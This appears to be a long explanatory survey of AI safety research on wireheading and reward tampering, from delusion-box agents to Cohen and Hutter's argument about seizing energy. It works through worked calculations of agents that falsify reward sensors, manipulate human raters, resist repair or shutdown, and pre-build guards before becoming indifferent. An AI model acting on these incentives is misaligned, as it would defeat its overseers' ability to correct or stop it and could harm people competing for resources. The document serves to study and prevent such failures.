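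An agent that already does well needs to be more confident that the box exists, because it has more to lose if the box doesn't. If $r$ is 1, the bound is also 1, and the agent has no reason to use the box.

Ring and Orseau claim only that the agent uses the box "no later than" this point. Their calculation assumes the least favourable case for the box, in which a failed attempt earns nothing and honest behaviour earns a perfect reward whenever there is no box. If honest behaviour instead earns $r$ whether or not the box exists, trying the box has the higher expected reward as soon as $P$ exceeds $r$. For $r = 0.5$, this lowers the threshold from 0.67 to 0.5. If a failed attempt also loses no reward, any chance that the box exists is enough. Hibbard adds that the agent can bring $P$ as close to 1 as it likes by exploring, so an agent that can explore freely will eventually pass any threshold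 below 1.

### The goal, prediction and knowledge seekers

The goal seeker's utility depends on its observations, so it can use the box to produce the observations that satisfy its goal. Suppose its goal is to see a message announcing that it has won a game. Winning takes at least 10 steps, but the box could produce that message in 3. Let $P$ be the probability that it does. Each step of delay halves the utility, so using the box has an expected utility of at least $P \times 2^{-3}$, while playing honestly has at most $2^{-10}$. The agent therefore uses the box if $P$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, which is less than 1 per cent.

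The prediction seeker uses the box to make its observations easy to predict. Each wrong prediction rules out environments that hold at least half of the remaining probability, so an environment with an initial probability of one in a million takes about 20 errors to identify. But the agent can use the box without identifying its environment exactly, as long as it learns that the environment has one. If environments with a box have a combined initial probability of one in a thousand, this takes about 10 errors. The agent can then have the box output endless zeros, which it predicts perfectly.

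A knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing by having the delusion box show it a row of zeros. Every environment with a delusion box would produce the same zeros, so seeing them cannot help the agent find out which of those environments it is in. It learns more by leaving the box alone and observing the inner environment.

The reward seeker needs to change only the reward, so it can still receive accurate information about everything else. The goal and prediction seekers have to overwrite their observations, so they stop receiving accurate information about the world. Ring and Orseau think this makes these two agents more like human drug users than the reward seeker is.

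Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" and support them with "arguments" rather than full proofs. The calculation for the reward seeker is nearly complete, assuming the agent has found the box. The result for the knowledge seeker covers only an agent that already knows its environment, but Ring and Orseau expect similar behaviour from an agent that is still learning about it. They conclude that a knowledge seeker may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. But an agent that only wants to learn is of little use to a designer who wants a chess player or a cleaning robot, and Hibbard looks for a remedy that would work for agents with other goals.

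### Keeping the goal and taking the signal

A realistic agent protects its utility function, but this doesn't stop it from using the box. If its utility is the reward it receives, it uses the box because the box gives it a reward of 1 at every step. It refuses to replace its utility function with a constant because its later self would then have no reason to play well or use the box, and would then collect less reward.

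Ring and Orseau note that the Gödel machine would use the box too. *AIXIjs* (2017), which documents a software demonstration of AIXI and related agents, calls wireheading "almost by definition" the most rational choice for an agent that wants to maximise reward.

Current-RF optimisation has the same limitation. It removes the incentive to rewrite the reward function, but the agent may still gain by falsifying the function's inputs. Everitt and colleagues (2021) call this *RF-input tampering*.

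### Utility computed from a model of the world

Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of the world from its actions and observations, and then applies its utility function to the state of the world according to that model. He got the idea from thinking about his own motives. When his dogs are out of sight, he believes that they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy, and he cares about this belief, not whether he can see them. When he watches a film on television, he sees events that he knows are make-believe, so they don't change his model of the real world.

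He gives two examples, both in small artificial environments. In the simpler one, the agent observes a variable that can be pictured as a lamp. Every four steps, the lamp turns on or off at random, then stays that way until the next change. At each step, the agent bets on whether the lamp will be on at the next step and receives a utility of 1 if it is right. It normally sees the lamp on a display, but it can make the display show whatever it wants.

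During an initial training period, the agent learns how its environment works. If it overrides the display for a step or two and then stops, the display usually goes back to what it showed before. Something other than the display must be storing that value, so the agent's model includes a lamp that is separate from the display. After training, the agent switches to its permanent utility function. The designer wrote this function before the model existed, so it refers to the lamp indirectly, as "the environment variable that is observed", and the agent matches that description to the lamp.

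If the agent watches the lamp, it can be certain of the next value on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other. Its average utility is

$$\tfrac34 \times 1 + \tfrac14 \times \tfrac12 = 0.875.$$

If the agent keeps overriding the display, it can no longer tell whether the lamp is on, so all its bets are guesses and its average utility falls to 0.5. It therefore leaves the display alone. If its utility function had referred to the display instead of the lamp, it could have made the display show "on", bet on "on" every time, and received a utility of 1 at every step.

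The agent values observation only because it improves its estimate of the lamp's state. It needs to look only on the step when the lamp may change. On the other three steps, it would neither lose nor gain anything if the display were false. Hibbard similarly argues that once an agent has an accurate model of an environment without randomness, it has no further use for observations.

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove the method works for a broad class of agents. Everitt and Hutter offer a more general argument in their 2016 paper. They also show that defining the utility function over states of the world isn't enough to stop an agent from rewiring its reward sensor. The sensor is part of the world, so a utility function could set the value of each state equal to the sensor's reading in that state, and an agent with this function would still rewire the sensor.

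To rule this out, Everitt and Hutter divide the state into the condition of the sensor and everything else, which they call the *inner state*. If utility depends only on the inner state, rewiring the sensor cannot raise utility. If the sensor's condition can change utility by at most $\varepsilon$, falsifying the signal raises utility by at most $\varepsilon$ compared with leaving the sensor alone and doing everything else the same. An exact maximiser would still take that small gain if rewiring did not lower its utility in some other way, so the bound protects the signal only if rewiring causes a separate loss of more than $\varepsilon$.

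### When people are part of the reward channel

For a goal such as making people happy, the designer may want people to judge the result. Marcus Hutter had already discussed the possibility of AIXI manipulating or threatening the people who give it reward. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard (2015) tries to prevent this.

His agent simulates how the people in its model of the world would rate a course of events, and combines their ratings into a utility. Since people's values change, the designer has to decide which date's values to use. If the agent always uses the latest values, it can keep up with the changes, but it can also raise its utility by making people easier to please. If it judges every action by people's values on one fixed date, it gains nothing by changing those values later. But the designer would want to move that date forward from time to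 time, and the agent might remove the part of its program that does this, just as a realistic agent may disable its own learning.

Hibbard's solution is to use people's values from just before each action and to check whether the action changed them. The agent compares two ratings of the same events:

$$\delta = (\text{rating by people after the action}) - (\text{rating by people before it}).$$

Suppose people would have rated the events at 0.5 before the action and rate them at 0.9 afterwards. Then $\delta$ is 0.4, and the agent gives the action a value of 0, the lowest possible. If they instead rate the events at 0.4 afterwards, $\delta$ is −0.1 and the action keeps its value of 0.5. Under the strictest of Hibbard's three versions, the action gets 0 if $\delta$ is positive at any later time. The looser versions use the average of $\delta$ over time or its trend.

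The check does not distinguish manipulation from education. Its strictest version would also give a value of 0 to a music lesson that helped people enjoy later concerts more. The agent also has to learn from its past actions which future actions would change people's values, so it could miss a form of manipulation unlike any it has tried. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the agent would avoid all such actions, and suggests that designers may have to rely on statistical confidence instead.

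### Treating reward as evidence

In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed building agents that start out uncertain about their utility function and learn it from experience. For each possible future history $h$, such a *value learner* works out how probable each utility function $u$ would be in the light of that history, and averages the utilities accordingly:

$$U(h) = \sum_u P(u \mid h)\, u(h).$$

The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected $U$. The post *value learners and wireheading* points out that $U$ is itself a utility function over histories. As the agent learns, it updates its estimate of what is valuable using a fixed rule.

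Whether the agent would tamper with its evidence depends on that rule. If people supply the evidence, the agent may gain by influencing them. The post's suggested test is whether the agent would expect to benefit from a magic button that rewrote human brains. An agent that learns from people how to flag pictures of the digit 9 might press it, even though its task is harmless. The post proposes that the agent predict people's feedback using a model in which its own actions cannot affect that feedback. The agent may have good evidence that this model is false, and the post concedes that using it anyway looks like "weird doublethink". *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies when agents have an incentive to influence what they learn about their values, and describes an "indifferent" agent that has no such incentive.

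Everitt and Hutter apply value learning to reward by having the agent treat its reward as evidence about the true utility function. When the agent observes a reward of $r$ in state $s$, it discards every utility function that gives $s$ a utility other than $r$. This alone does not prevent wireheading. All the remaining functions give $s$ a utility of $r$, so the expected utility of $s$ is also $r$, and the agent is again maximising reward.

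In one example, a chess agent can either lose or keep the game undecided. It gives a probability of 2/3 to the true utility function, which scores a loss at −1, and 1/3 to a false one, which scores a loss at 1. Both score an undecided game at 0. Suppose the agent plans to lose on purpose and set its sensor to always report 1. Only the false function scores a loss at 1, so the agent would become certain that its goal had always been to lose. It therefore values this plan at 1 and an undecided game at 0, and chooses the plan.

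Everitt and Hutter prevent this by restricting the agent's actions. The agent can predict its reward either from how it thinks its sensors work or from what it believes about the true utility function. When the sensor works properly, the two predictions should agree. If the agent loses with a fixed sensor, its knowledge of the sensor implies a reward of 1 for certain, but its beliefs about the utility function give that reward a probability of only 1/3. Everitt and Hutter allow only actions after which the two predictions are sure to agree, which rules out this plan. Losing with a working sensor is still allowed, but its value is

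$$\tfrac23 \times (-1) + \tfrac13 \times 1 = -\tfrac13,$$

so the agent prefers to keep the game undecided.

They prove that, for the actions that remain, the value of an action $a$ reduces to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s),$$

where $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s$ and $C(u)$ is the agent's present probability for the utility function $u$. The reward no longer appears, so the agent has nothing to gain by falsifying it. It can still learn from the rewards it receives, but it cannot choose an action because it expects the action to push its beliefs in a particular direction. Everitt and Hutter, who base the restriction on a principle of Armstrong's, compare this to looking in a fridge. Seeing milk there should tell you that there is milk, but deciding to look should not.

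They also tested the idea in a simulation with 20 states and rewards from −3 to 3. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state in which its sensor falsely reported 3. With most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states in which the sensor was accurate. The simulation and the proof both cover only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The proof also assumes that the agent's beliefs about utility match its beliefs about reward whenever the sensor works. It shows only that the agent has no incentive to falsify the reward. The reward could still be falsified by accident or through somebody else's interference.

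### Wrong models and wrong specifications

One objection to all these remedies is that the agent still has to learn about the world from percepts. If its model is wrong, it may maximise the utility of a world that doesn't exist. Hibbard replied in 2013 that agents with inaccurate models will fail seriously in much simpler ways than wireheading, just as he might shoot himself in the head if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

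This answer is reasonable for large errors, because an agent that misunderstands its surroundings that badly would also be bad at tampering with its reward. But an agent with an accurate model can still have a badly specified utility function. In the lamp example, the agent could have matched "the environment variable that is observed" to the display instead of the lamp. Its predictions would have been just as accurate, but it would have overridden the display.

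In his 2012 paper, Hibbard admits that a specification may match nothing in the agent's model, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. A specification that matches the wrong thing is more dangerous, because the agent will pursue the wrong goal competently. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that work. His example is a utility function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy. To use it, the agent must recognise both John Smith and his health.

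Value learning doesn't remove this difficulty. Everitt and Hutter can rule out every form of wireheading only if none of the utility functions the agent considers depends on the sensor's condition. No reward can be evidence against a function that simply returns the sensor's reading, because that function fits every reward the agent could receive, whether or not the sensor is accurate. They hope the agent will initially give such functions too little probability to matter.

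The more an agent would gain by taking over its reward signal, the less probability it needs to give to a utility function that values the signal itself. Suppose an agent may take any action and scores each one by its present probabilities for the utility functions, as in Everitt and Hutter's formula, without updating them on the reward the action would produce. It has narrowed the possibilities to two functions. One scores the chess result, and the other, to which the agent gives probability $w$, repeats the sensor's report. Honest play is worth 0.2 by either function, as in the first section. Rewiring the sensor and forfeiting the game is worth 1 by the sensor function and $-1$ by the chess function, so its expected value is $w - (1-w) = 2w - 1$, and the agent rewires the sensor if $w$ is above 0.6. As long as the sensor works, both functions predict the same rewards, so playing more games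 will not change $w$.

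## Once reward is fixed at its maximum, does the agent still protect the future?

An agent that rewires its sensor to report 1 every time cannot raise its reward any further, but it could still lose that reward if somebody repaired the sensor or switched off the agent. Readers of Jacob Cannell's essay "The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine" argued in the comments about whether such an agent would try to prevent this. Cannell published the essay on the forum LessWrong on 24 June 2015, according to *A Decade Later* (2025), an anniversary post from the company he runs.

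One reader held that a reinforcement learner has to stay alive to collect more reward, so even if it had set its reward to infinity, it would still take time into account and preserve itself. Another replied that a planner compares plans and moves towards those with higher expected reward. If every plan has infinite expected reward, the comparison favours none of them, and reward no longer determines what the agent does. The second reader suspected that the first was assuming some part of the agent would keep adding up reward over time and that the agent couldn't alter that part. The second reader asked why an agent that wanted a perfect score would leave that part alone when it could still lower the score.

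The two readers were thinking of different changes. The agent's next actions depend on which number it has fixed, whether that number is finite, and whether the agent can foresee its own end.

### A finite reward at every step

Suppose that the agent has fixed its reward at 1 per step, and that it will keep this reward for $T$ steps and receive 0 afterwards. The value of its future is

$$1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} = \frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

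With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 63 if the reward lasts 100 steps, 87 if it lasts 200 and 100 if it never stops. The agent's old task no longer appears in the formula, so winning or losing at chess doesn't affect what it chooses. Only $T$ still matters, and a larger $T$ is always better, so the first reader is right about this agent.

Even with its reward fixed at the maximum for each step, the agent still has something to want, because the sum of its rewards reaches its maximum only if the reward never stops. To think otherwise is to confuse the reward for one step with the sum.

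The value also rises more and more slowly as $T$ grows, which makes the agent cautious. An even chance of keeping the reward forever or losing it immediately is worth 50, so the agent would prefer a guaranteed 100 steps of reward.

### A constant score for every plan

The second reader's agent has altered the part of its program that scores plans. Suppose this part now gives every plan a score of 100. A plan to guard the power supply then scores the same as a plan to let somebody cut it off. The agent could also make all plans score equally by tampering with the routine that adds up reward over time, so that it always returns the total for an endless run of perfect rewards.

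When all plans tie, the agent's action depends on its tie-breaking rule. Ring and Orseau have their agents break ties in a fixed alphabetical order, so an agent whose plans always tie will keep taking the first action on its list, whether that is "wait" or "open the valve". An indifferent agent therefore has no reason to resist anyone who wants to stop it, but it won't necessarily be inactive or harmless.

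An agent that gets a utility of 1 at every step can still prefer some plans to others. If it adds up utility only while it is running, a plan that keeps it running for 200 steps scores higher than one that keeps it running for 100. To become wholly indifferent, it has to assign the same utility to the steps after its own destruction, or replace the sum with a constant.

### What the altered chess agent would guard

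The chess agent in the first section changed its utility function and left its reward signal alone. Everitt and colleagues say the main risk from hedonistic agents is that they become survival agents. They point out that computer viruses, which are very simple survival agents, can already be hard to stop. They leave open when the altered agent would become a survival agent and when it would be indifferent to being shut down.

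Whether the agent still protects the future depends largely on two details of its formula. One is whether the agent scores a later step with the function in force at that step or with the constant function it has now. The other is whether steps after a shutdown count. For example, suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the old function would give an average of 0.6 per step.

| How the altered agent scores later steps | Left alone | Old function restored | Shut down |
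|---|---|---|---|
| With the function in force at each step, while it is running | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| With its present constant, while it is running | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| With its present constant, whether or not it is running | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The agent in the top row is hedonistic and resists both the repair and the shutdown. It might tolerate a brief repair if it could submit the command again, in which case it would guard its access to the command. The agent in the middle row would let its designers restore the old function, because its present function gives 1 to everything that follows, but would resist being switched off. The agent in the bottom row has no reason to resist the repair or the shutdown.

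The top row is therefore the worst case that Everitt and colleagues describe, and the bottom row is their benign case. Their model cannot distinguish between the rows, partly because its histories never end.

### Infinite reward

An infinite reward stays infinite when the agent multiplies it by a discount factor or a probability, so neither delay nor risk lowers its expected value. A plan that gives the agent a 99 per cent chance of keeping its infinite reward ties with one that gives it a 1 per cent chance. The first reader was therefore wrong about a literally infinite reward, although time matters for any finite reward under the usual sum.

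A plan that was certain to bring no more infinite reward would still rank below the others. But if the agent gets the infinite reward for the present step whatever it does, even a plan that leads to immediate shutdown has an infinite total, so all plans tie.

Very large finite rewards don't have this effect. A reward of a billion per step multiplies the value of every plan by a billion, so their order doesn't change. But suppose the machine caps every total at the largest number it can store, and the agent sets its reward to that number. The first step's reward then brings the total to the cap, later rewards add nothing, and the plans tie as if the reward were infinite.

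An agent that doesn't discount can have the same problem with a reward of only 1 per step. If it faces a constant risk of losing the reward at each step, its expected total is finite, and it prefers a lower risk. But any plan with even a tiny chance of keeping the reward for ever has an infinite expected total. The agent cannot rank two such plans, so it would have no reason to choose the safer one.

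A designer could break these ties by telling the agent to compare the probabilities of infinite reward directly. The agent would then accept any finite loss to protect its reward, even if that made infinite reward only slightly more likely. This objective would differ from maximising expected value and would be more dangerous.

### An agent that cannot foresee its own end

An agent with the anvil problem expects to keep receiving percepts whatever happens to the machine it runs on. Once it has taken over its reward signal, it predicts a reward of 1 at every later step under every plan that leaves the signal alone. Those plans all have the same value, $1/(1-\gamma)$, including the ones in which its machine is about to fall off a cliff. The agent looks indifferent to death because it wrongly predicts that its rewards will continue. If its model of the world improved, it would start to defend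 itself.

This agent may still defend the signal. It can predict that a technician who reaches the sensor will lower the reported reward, because the drop would appear in its percepts. It would lock the door to the sensor but leave the power switch unguarded.

Taking over the reward signal also undoes any training that used low rewards as pain signals. A robot trained this way now receives a reward of 1 whether or not it has just hit a wall, so if it keeps learning from its rewards, it will learn that collisions don't lower them. It would become careless with its body when it had the most reward to lose.

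AIXI does take the risk of death into account if the missing probability in its beliefs stands for death. With its reward fixed at 1, it would choose the plan it considered least likely to lead to death. But Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death shrinks the longer it survives. Its reason to put any resources into protection shrinks as well.

### When a reward seeker becomes a survival agent

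A participant in the LessWrong discussion cited Ring and Orseau for a mathematical argument that the agent would preserve itself. In the second half of their paper, an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs the agent's code, but the environment can overwrite that code. Each action contains a program for the delusion box, an action in the inner environment and a proposed next version of the agent's code. The environment then returns the code that will run next, which may differ from the agent's proposal.

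For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which receives a utility of 1 at each step if its code is still the original code $c_0$, and 0 otherwise. Like the reward seeker, it counts every step equally up to a constant horizon.

Their Statement 6 is that the two agents are equivalent in a special case. In this case, the environment can run only two programs, the original agent and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output 0. The agent's observations have room for both the true reward and the falsified one, so it loses no information by using the box. Both agents already know their environment.

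The argument is short. Since the two agents have the same horizon, it is enough to show that they receive the same utility at every step. If the original code is running, it is optimal, so it sets the box to give a reward of 1. If it is not running, the simpleton is, and the reward is 0. Writing $c_{t-1}$ for the code that acted just before the reward $r_t$ arrived,

$$r_t = 1 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad c_{t-1} = c_0.$$

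The right-hand side is the survival agent's condition for a utility of 1. The two agents therefore give every plan the same value.

The conclusion that the reward seeker would protect its code depends mostly on the assumption that only the simpleton could replace it. Suppose the environment could also install a third program, one that set the box to 1 and guarded it better than the original does. The reward would keep arriving, and Ring and Orseau's formula would count it whichever program was running. The survival agent would refuse this replacement, but the reward seeker would accept it, because it protects its code only to keep the reward coming.

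Ring and Orseau think the special case suggests that real reward seekers with something like a delusion box could behave exactly like survival agents under reasonable circumstances. They expect, but do not prove, that an agent that has to learn its environment would behave similarly and match the survival agent in the limit.

An agent whose goal is survival may learn little. In Statement 5, Ring and Orseau describe an environment that responds to a certain action by deleting the agent's program for one step and then restoring it. Once a survival agent thinks this environment is likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it will not find out if the environment has since become harmless.

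The reward seeker can still watch for threats while using the box. The goal seeker generally cannot, so Ring and Orseau expect it either to make itself safe first, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, or to pursue its goal without the box. By their definition it can reach its goal only once, so after that every plan is worth 0 and it has nothing left to protect. The knowledge seeker behaves much as before, though the threat of death makes it more timid.

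### What protection is worth

How much would an agent give up to protect a reward it has taken over? The figures that follow are illustrative and come from none of these papers. Suppose that the agent receives 1 per step and that after each step it has a chance $p$ of losing the reward for good. The value of its future is this step's reward plus the discounted value of the same situation one step later, if the reward survives:

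$$V = 1 + \gamma(1-p)V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a risk of 1 per cent per step gives a value of about 50. Cutting the risk to 0.1 per cent raises it to about 91. Now suppose that the agent has to go without reward for $n$ steps while it builds the protection, and that the old risk applies until it finishes. Building is worthwhile if

$$(0.99 \times 0.99)^n \times 91 > 50,$$

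which holds for up to 29 steps. The result depends heavily on the discount factor:

| $\gamma$ | Value at 1% risk | Value at 0.1% risk | Most reward-free steps worth spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 91 | 29 |
| 0.999 | 91 | 500 | 154 |

With these risks, an agent will give up a full step of reward only if its $\gamma$ is at least about 0.92. At $\gamma = 0.5$, it would give up less than 1 per cent of one step's reward.

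Even a patient agent may not give up reward for protection if the danger is already small. With $\gamma = 0.99$, cutting the risk from 0.01 to 0.001 per cent is not worth one step without reward, because discounting shrinks the distant rewards that the protection would save. An AIXI that had become confident of its survival would be in this position.

The calculation also assumes that the agent gets no reward after a loss. This is right for a shutdown, but after a repair the agent could go back to earning reward honestly, so an agent that does well at its intended task has less reason to defend the shortcut. If honest work earns 0.6 per step, the agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ would spend at most 13 reward-free steps protecting against a repair, down from 29.

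The formula measures time in steps, so the agent could also benefit from running faster. Suppose the danger is 1 per cent per second. At one step per second, the value is about 50. At ten steps per second, the risk per step falls to about 0.1 per cent and the value rises to 91. Provided the reward arrives at every step, a tenfold increase in speed raises the value as much as a tenfold reduction in danger. The agent also looks less far ahead in real time, since an effective horizon of 100 steps now covers 10 seconds instead of 100.

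### Defence that costs no reward

The trade-offs in the table apply if the agent has to interrupt its reward to protect it. A chess agent that earns its reward by playing has to do this, since it cannot build a fence and play chess at the same time. Once it controls the reward signal, it receives a reward of 1 whether it builds a fence, plays chess or does nothing.

Once reward is fixed at its maximum, the agent may not have to give up any of it to defend itself. The agent with $\gamma = 0.5$ builds the protection because doing so raises its value from 1.98 to 2.00. It would make the same choice with any $\gamma$ above 0. A steep discount limits how much present reward an agent will give up for the future, but this agent doesn't have to give up any. Designers therefore cannot rely on impatience to keep it from defending itself.

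A strict cut-off is different from a steep discount. Suppose a shutdown is due in 50 steps and preventing it takes 30 steps of preparation. An agent with a constant horizon of 10 steps sees no difference between preparing and not preparing until the shutdown is 10 steps away, which is too late to prepare. A geometric discounter sees a difference from the start, however small. An agent with a fixed lifetime stops defending its reward when that lifetime ends, and an agent with $\gamma = 0$ never defends it.

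Defence may be risky even when it doesn't reduce reward, because it could damage the channel or provoke the people it is meant to keep out. Suppose the agent can permanently cut its risk of losing everything from 1 to 0.1 per cent per step, but the attempt itself has a one-off chance $q$ of losing everything, in place of the usual risk on that step. The attempt is worthwhile if $q$ is below about 45 per cent when $\gamma = 0.99$, or below about 1.9 per cent when $\gamma = 0.5$. Both agents defend themselves, but the more patient one would accept a much larger risk to do so.

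These comparisons assume an exact maximiser. For the agent with $\gamma = 0.5$, protection raises the value by about 0.9 per cent. A planner whose estimates were off by 5 per cent would often miss the difference.

### Protection arranged in advance

Whether an agent would make its utility function constant to avoid disappointment depends on which utility function it uses to judge the change. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ has taken over its reward signal. While it guards the signal, the chance that somebody permanently repairs it is 0.1 per cent per step, and after a repair the agent receives 0. If the agent makes its utility function constant, it will stop guarding the signal, and the chance of repair will rise to 1 per cent per step.

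| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of making it constant | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 91 | 50 | Keeps it |
| Ignorant | 91 | 91 | Tie |
| Hedonistic | 91 | 100 | Makes it constant |

The realistic agent judges a change to its utility function by the reward it expects to receive, and a later self that doesn't care about protecting the reward signal will receive less. The ignorant agent assumes that it will keep protecting the signal after the change. The hedonistic agent knows that its new utility function will give it a perfect score even if the signal is repaired.

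The realistic agent has no objection to the change if the protection doesn't depend on its later choices. If the agent first installs an automatic guard that holds the risk at 0.1 per cent, the future is worth 91 with or without the change, so the agent is indifferent between accepting and refusing.

Some takeovers do give it a reason to accept. Take an offer like the second version of the Simpleton Gambit, which provides a reward of 1 at every step but leaves the agent unable to choose anything afterwards. Suppose that honest work pays 0.6 per step at no risk, for a total of 60, and that the reward from the offer has a 1 per cent chance per step of failing for good. Accepting at once is worth 50, so the agent declines. If it could first build a guard that cut the risk to 0.1 per cent, and building took 20 steps without reward, the whole plan would be worth

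$$0.99^{20} \times 91 \approx 74.$$

The agent therefore builds the guard and then accepts. It would do the same if building took as many as 41 steps.

After the change, the agent would not react to any threat. People might conclude that it was safe to switch off, although the guard would still be running. The agent's indifference is little evidence of how hard it will be to stop, because the resistance may already be in place. Negotiating an end to that resistance would also be harder, since no one would be left who could call off the guard or had a reason to do so.

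### When the highest reward is zero

The calculations so far have used rewards between 0 and 1. If rewards run from −1 to 0, an agent that takes over its signal receives 0 at every step, which is also AIXI's default value for death. The total is 0 whether the agent keeps this reward for 10 steps or forever, so it gains nothing by keeping it longer.

Martin and colleagues leave out cases in which every action has a value of 0, because they see no interesting decision in them. In those cases, whether the agent kept running would depend on its tie-breaking rule.

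It would not be indifferent to everything, however. For an agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ that would earn 0.6 per step from honest play on the higher range and −0.4 on the lower one, the possible futures are worth:

| Range of rewards | Signal stays in its control | Signal repaired | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 |

On the lower range, the agent would resist a technician who came to repair the signal but would have no reason to resist one who came to switch the agent off. It might even prefer being switched off. If each step carries a 1 per cent risk of a permanent repair, carrying on is worth about −0.33 and death is worth 0, so the agent would choose to die now unless it could count on being able to die just before the repair took effect.

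All this depends on the reward for death staying at its default. If the designer also lowers that reward to −1 per step when lowering the others, the agent defends itself against both technicians, as it would with the higher reward range.

The tie also weakens the safety measure that Martin and colleagues suggested, in which negative rewards give a capable agent a reason to destroy itself. An agent capable enough to do that may also be able to set its own reward to 0. If it could hold the reward there without risk, it would value both options equally, and the designer could no longer count on it to destroy itself.

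## How far would such an agent go to defend its reward?

The calculations in the previous section covered one protective measure at a time, but an agent that has built one guard can always consider building another. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an advanced agent would have an incentive to take over its reward. In an article about the paper for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter add that the agent's efforts to secure the reward could leave people without the energy they need to survive. Other writers conclude almost the opposite, that an agent able to hack its reward would do so and then leave people alone.

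### The box and the camera

Cohen and Hutter imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and the agent receives the number in the picture as its reward. Because the box is always right, any trouble must come from how the number reaches the agent, not from the designer's choice of measure.

The agent has to work out what determines its reward. It could infer that the reward equals the number on the box, which Cohen calls the *distal* model, or that the reward equals the number the camera records, which he calls the *proximal* model. Both models fit the agent's past rewards equally well if nothing has ever come between the box and the camera.

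The agent can test the models by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, which refutes the distal model. No test could have given the opposite result, because every reward passes through the camera. From then on, the agent tries to maximise the number the camera records.

In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen sets out six assumptions behind the argument:

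1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it seeks information that is worth more than it costs.
3. It does not start out with a strong bias towards the distal model.
4. Testing the two models costs little.
5. Its range of actions is rich enough that some course of action would probably let it take over the world.
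6. It can beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

The second and fourth assumptions depend on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose that honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step and that running a test means giving up one step's reward. If the proximal model is right, the agent can then hold its reward at 1, which gains 0.4 at every later step. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, those later steps have a total weight of 99, so the test is worthwhile if the agent gives the proximal model a probability above $0.6/(0.4 \times 99)$, or about 1.5 per cent. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the threshold is about 17 per cent. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the test is never worthwhile, because it can gain at most 0.4, which is less than the 0.6 given up.

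Cohen says that the third assumption would probably fail for an agent that only plays chess. "I get reward when I win" is a much simpler hypothesis than one involving a planet, a computer and a program that evaluates the game, and such an agent would not use any moves to test which is true. But an agent that works with cameras and computers has to model them anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity. How strongly a real learning system would favour the simpler hypothesis is an empirical question that the thought experiment cannot settle.

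One of the interviewers suggested covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that a slightly longer proximal model would still fit the data. If the designer presses a button to cancel a reward, the agent can conclude that reward equals what the camera sees *unless someone presses the button*. He thought it might be possible to make the proximal model so complicated that the agent would never consider it, and said he would like people to investigate this.

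### From one camera to all available energy

An agent that only held up a piece of paper would soon lose its reward, because people would notice and switch it off. Cohen makes the same point about an agent that overwrites the memory cell where its reward is stored. To keep its reward, the agent also has to stop people from intervening.

Even without human interference, an asteroid or a cosmic ray could damage the camera. Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent could always use more energy to reduce such risks. In the interview, Cohen gives the example of raising the probability of keeping a perfect reward for a million years from $1 - 10^{-6}$ to $1 - 10^{-7}$. The agent would have reason to use energy for even this small gain, because its objective doesn't penalise energy use unless that use reduces reward. People need some of the same energy to grow food, so the agent would be competing with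 them for it.

The first four assumptions imply only that the agent would take control of its reward. The fifth and sixth imply that it could win a conflict with people, but they don't explain why there would be one. The conclusion that the agent would come into conflict with people therefore depends on a further premise, that more resources always make the reward a little safer with no downside for the agent. If modest protection were enough, an agent could satisfy all six assumptions and still leave most of the world's energy to everyone else.

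Cohen doubts that other reward-maximising AI systems could keep such an agent in check, because the most advanced agent could offer to secure maximal reward for all of them if they didn't interfere. Two equally capable agents would also have reason to cooperate, since a single defence against comets would protect both. Cohen expects that rewarding one agent for keeping the other's reward low would stop working as soon as either gained an advantage. This reasoning assumes that the other systems would also take over their own reward if they could, so it doesn't apply to systems with other goals.

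### The case for a harmless hack

The opposing view is best known from a tweet by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, who wrote that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". The blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* quotes the tweet and describes it as tongue-in-cheek. The "theorem", named after an idle film character, has no proof, but people have used it as a serious argument.

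A LessWrong post, *The Lebowski Theorem*, states the argument in more detail without endorsing it. Suppose an AI's objective is to maximise the number of smiles its cameras record. It could convert the solar system into tiny smiling faces, but feeding pictures of smiles to the cameras or changing the counter directly would be quicker and less risky. According to the argument, for any catastrophic plan there is an easier hack that scores just as well.

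This argument compares ways to obtain a high reward but leaves out what it takes to keep one. A commenter on the post objects that an AI which hacked its reward directly would be switched off within days, whereas one that built a second AI to maximise its reward could keep the maximum until the sun burned out. Another commenter asks whether the theorem assumes that the AI is lazy. A reward maximiser avoids effort only if the effort lowers its expected reward, and after the hack, effort may not lower it.

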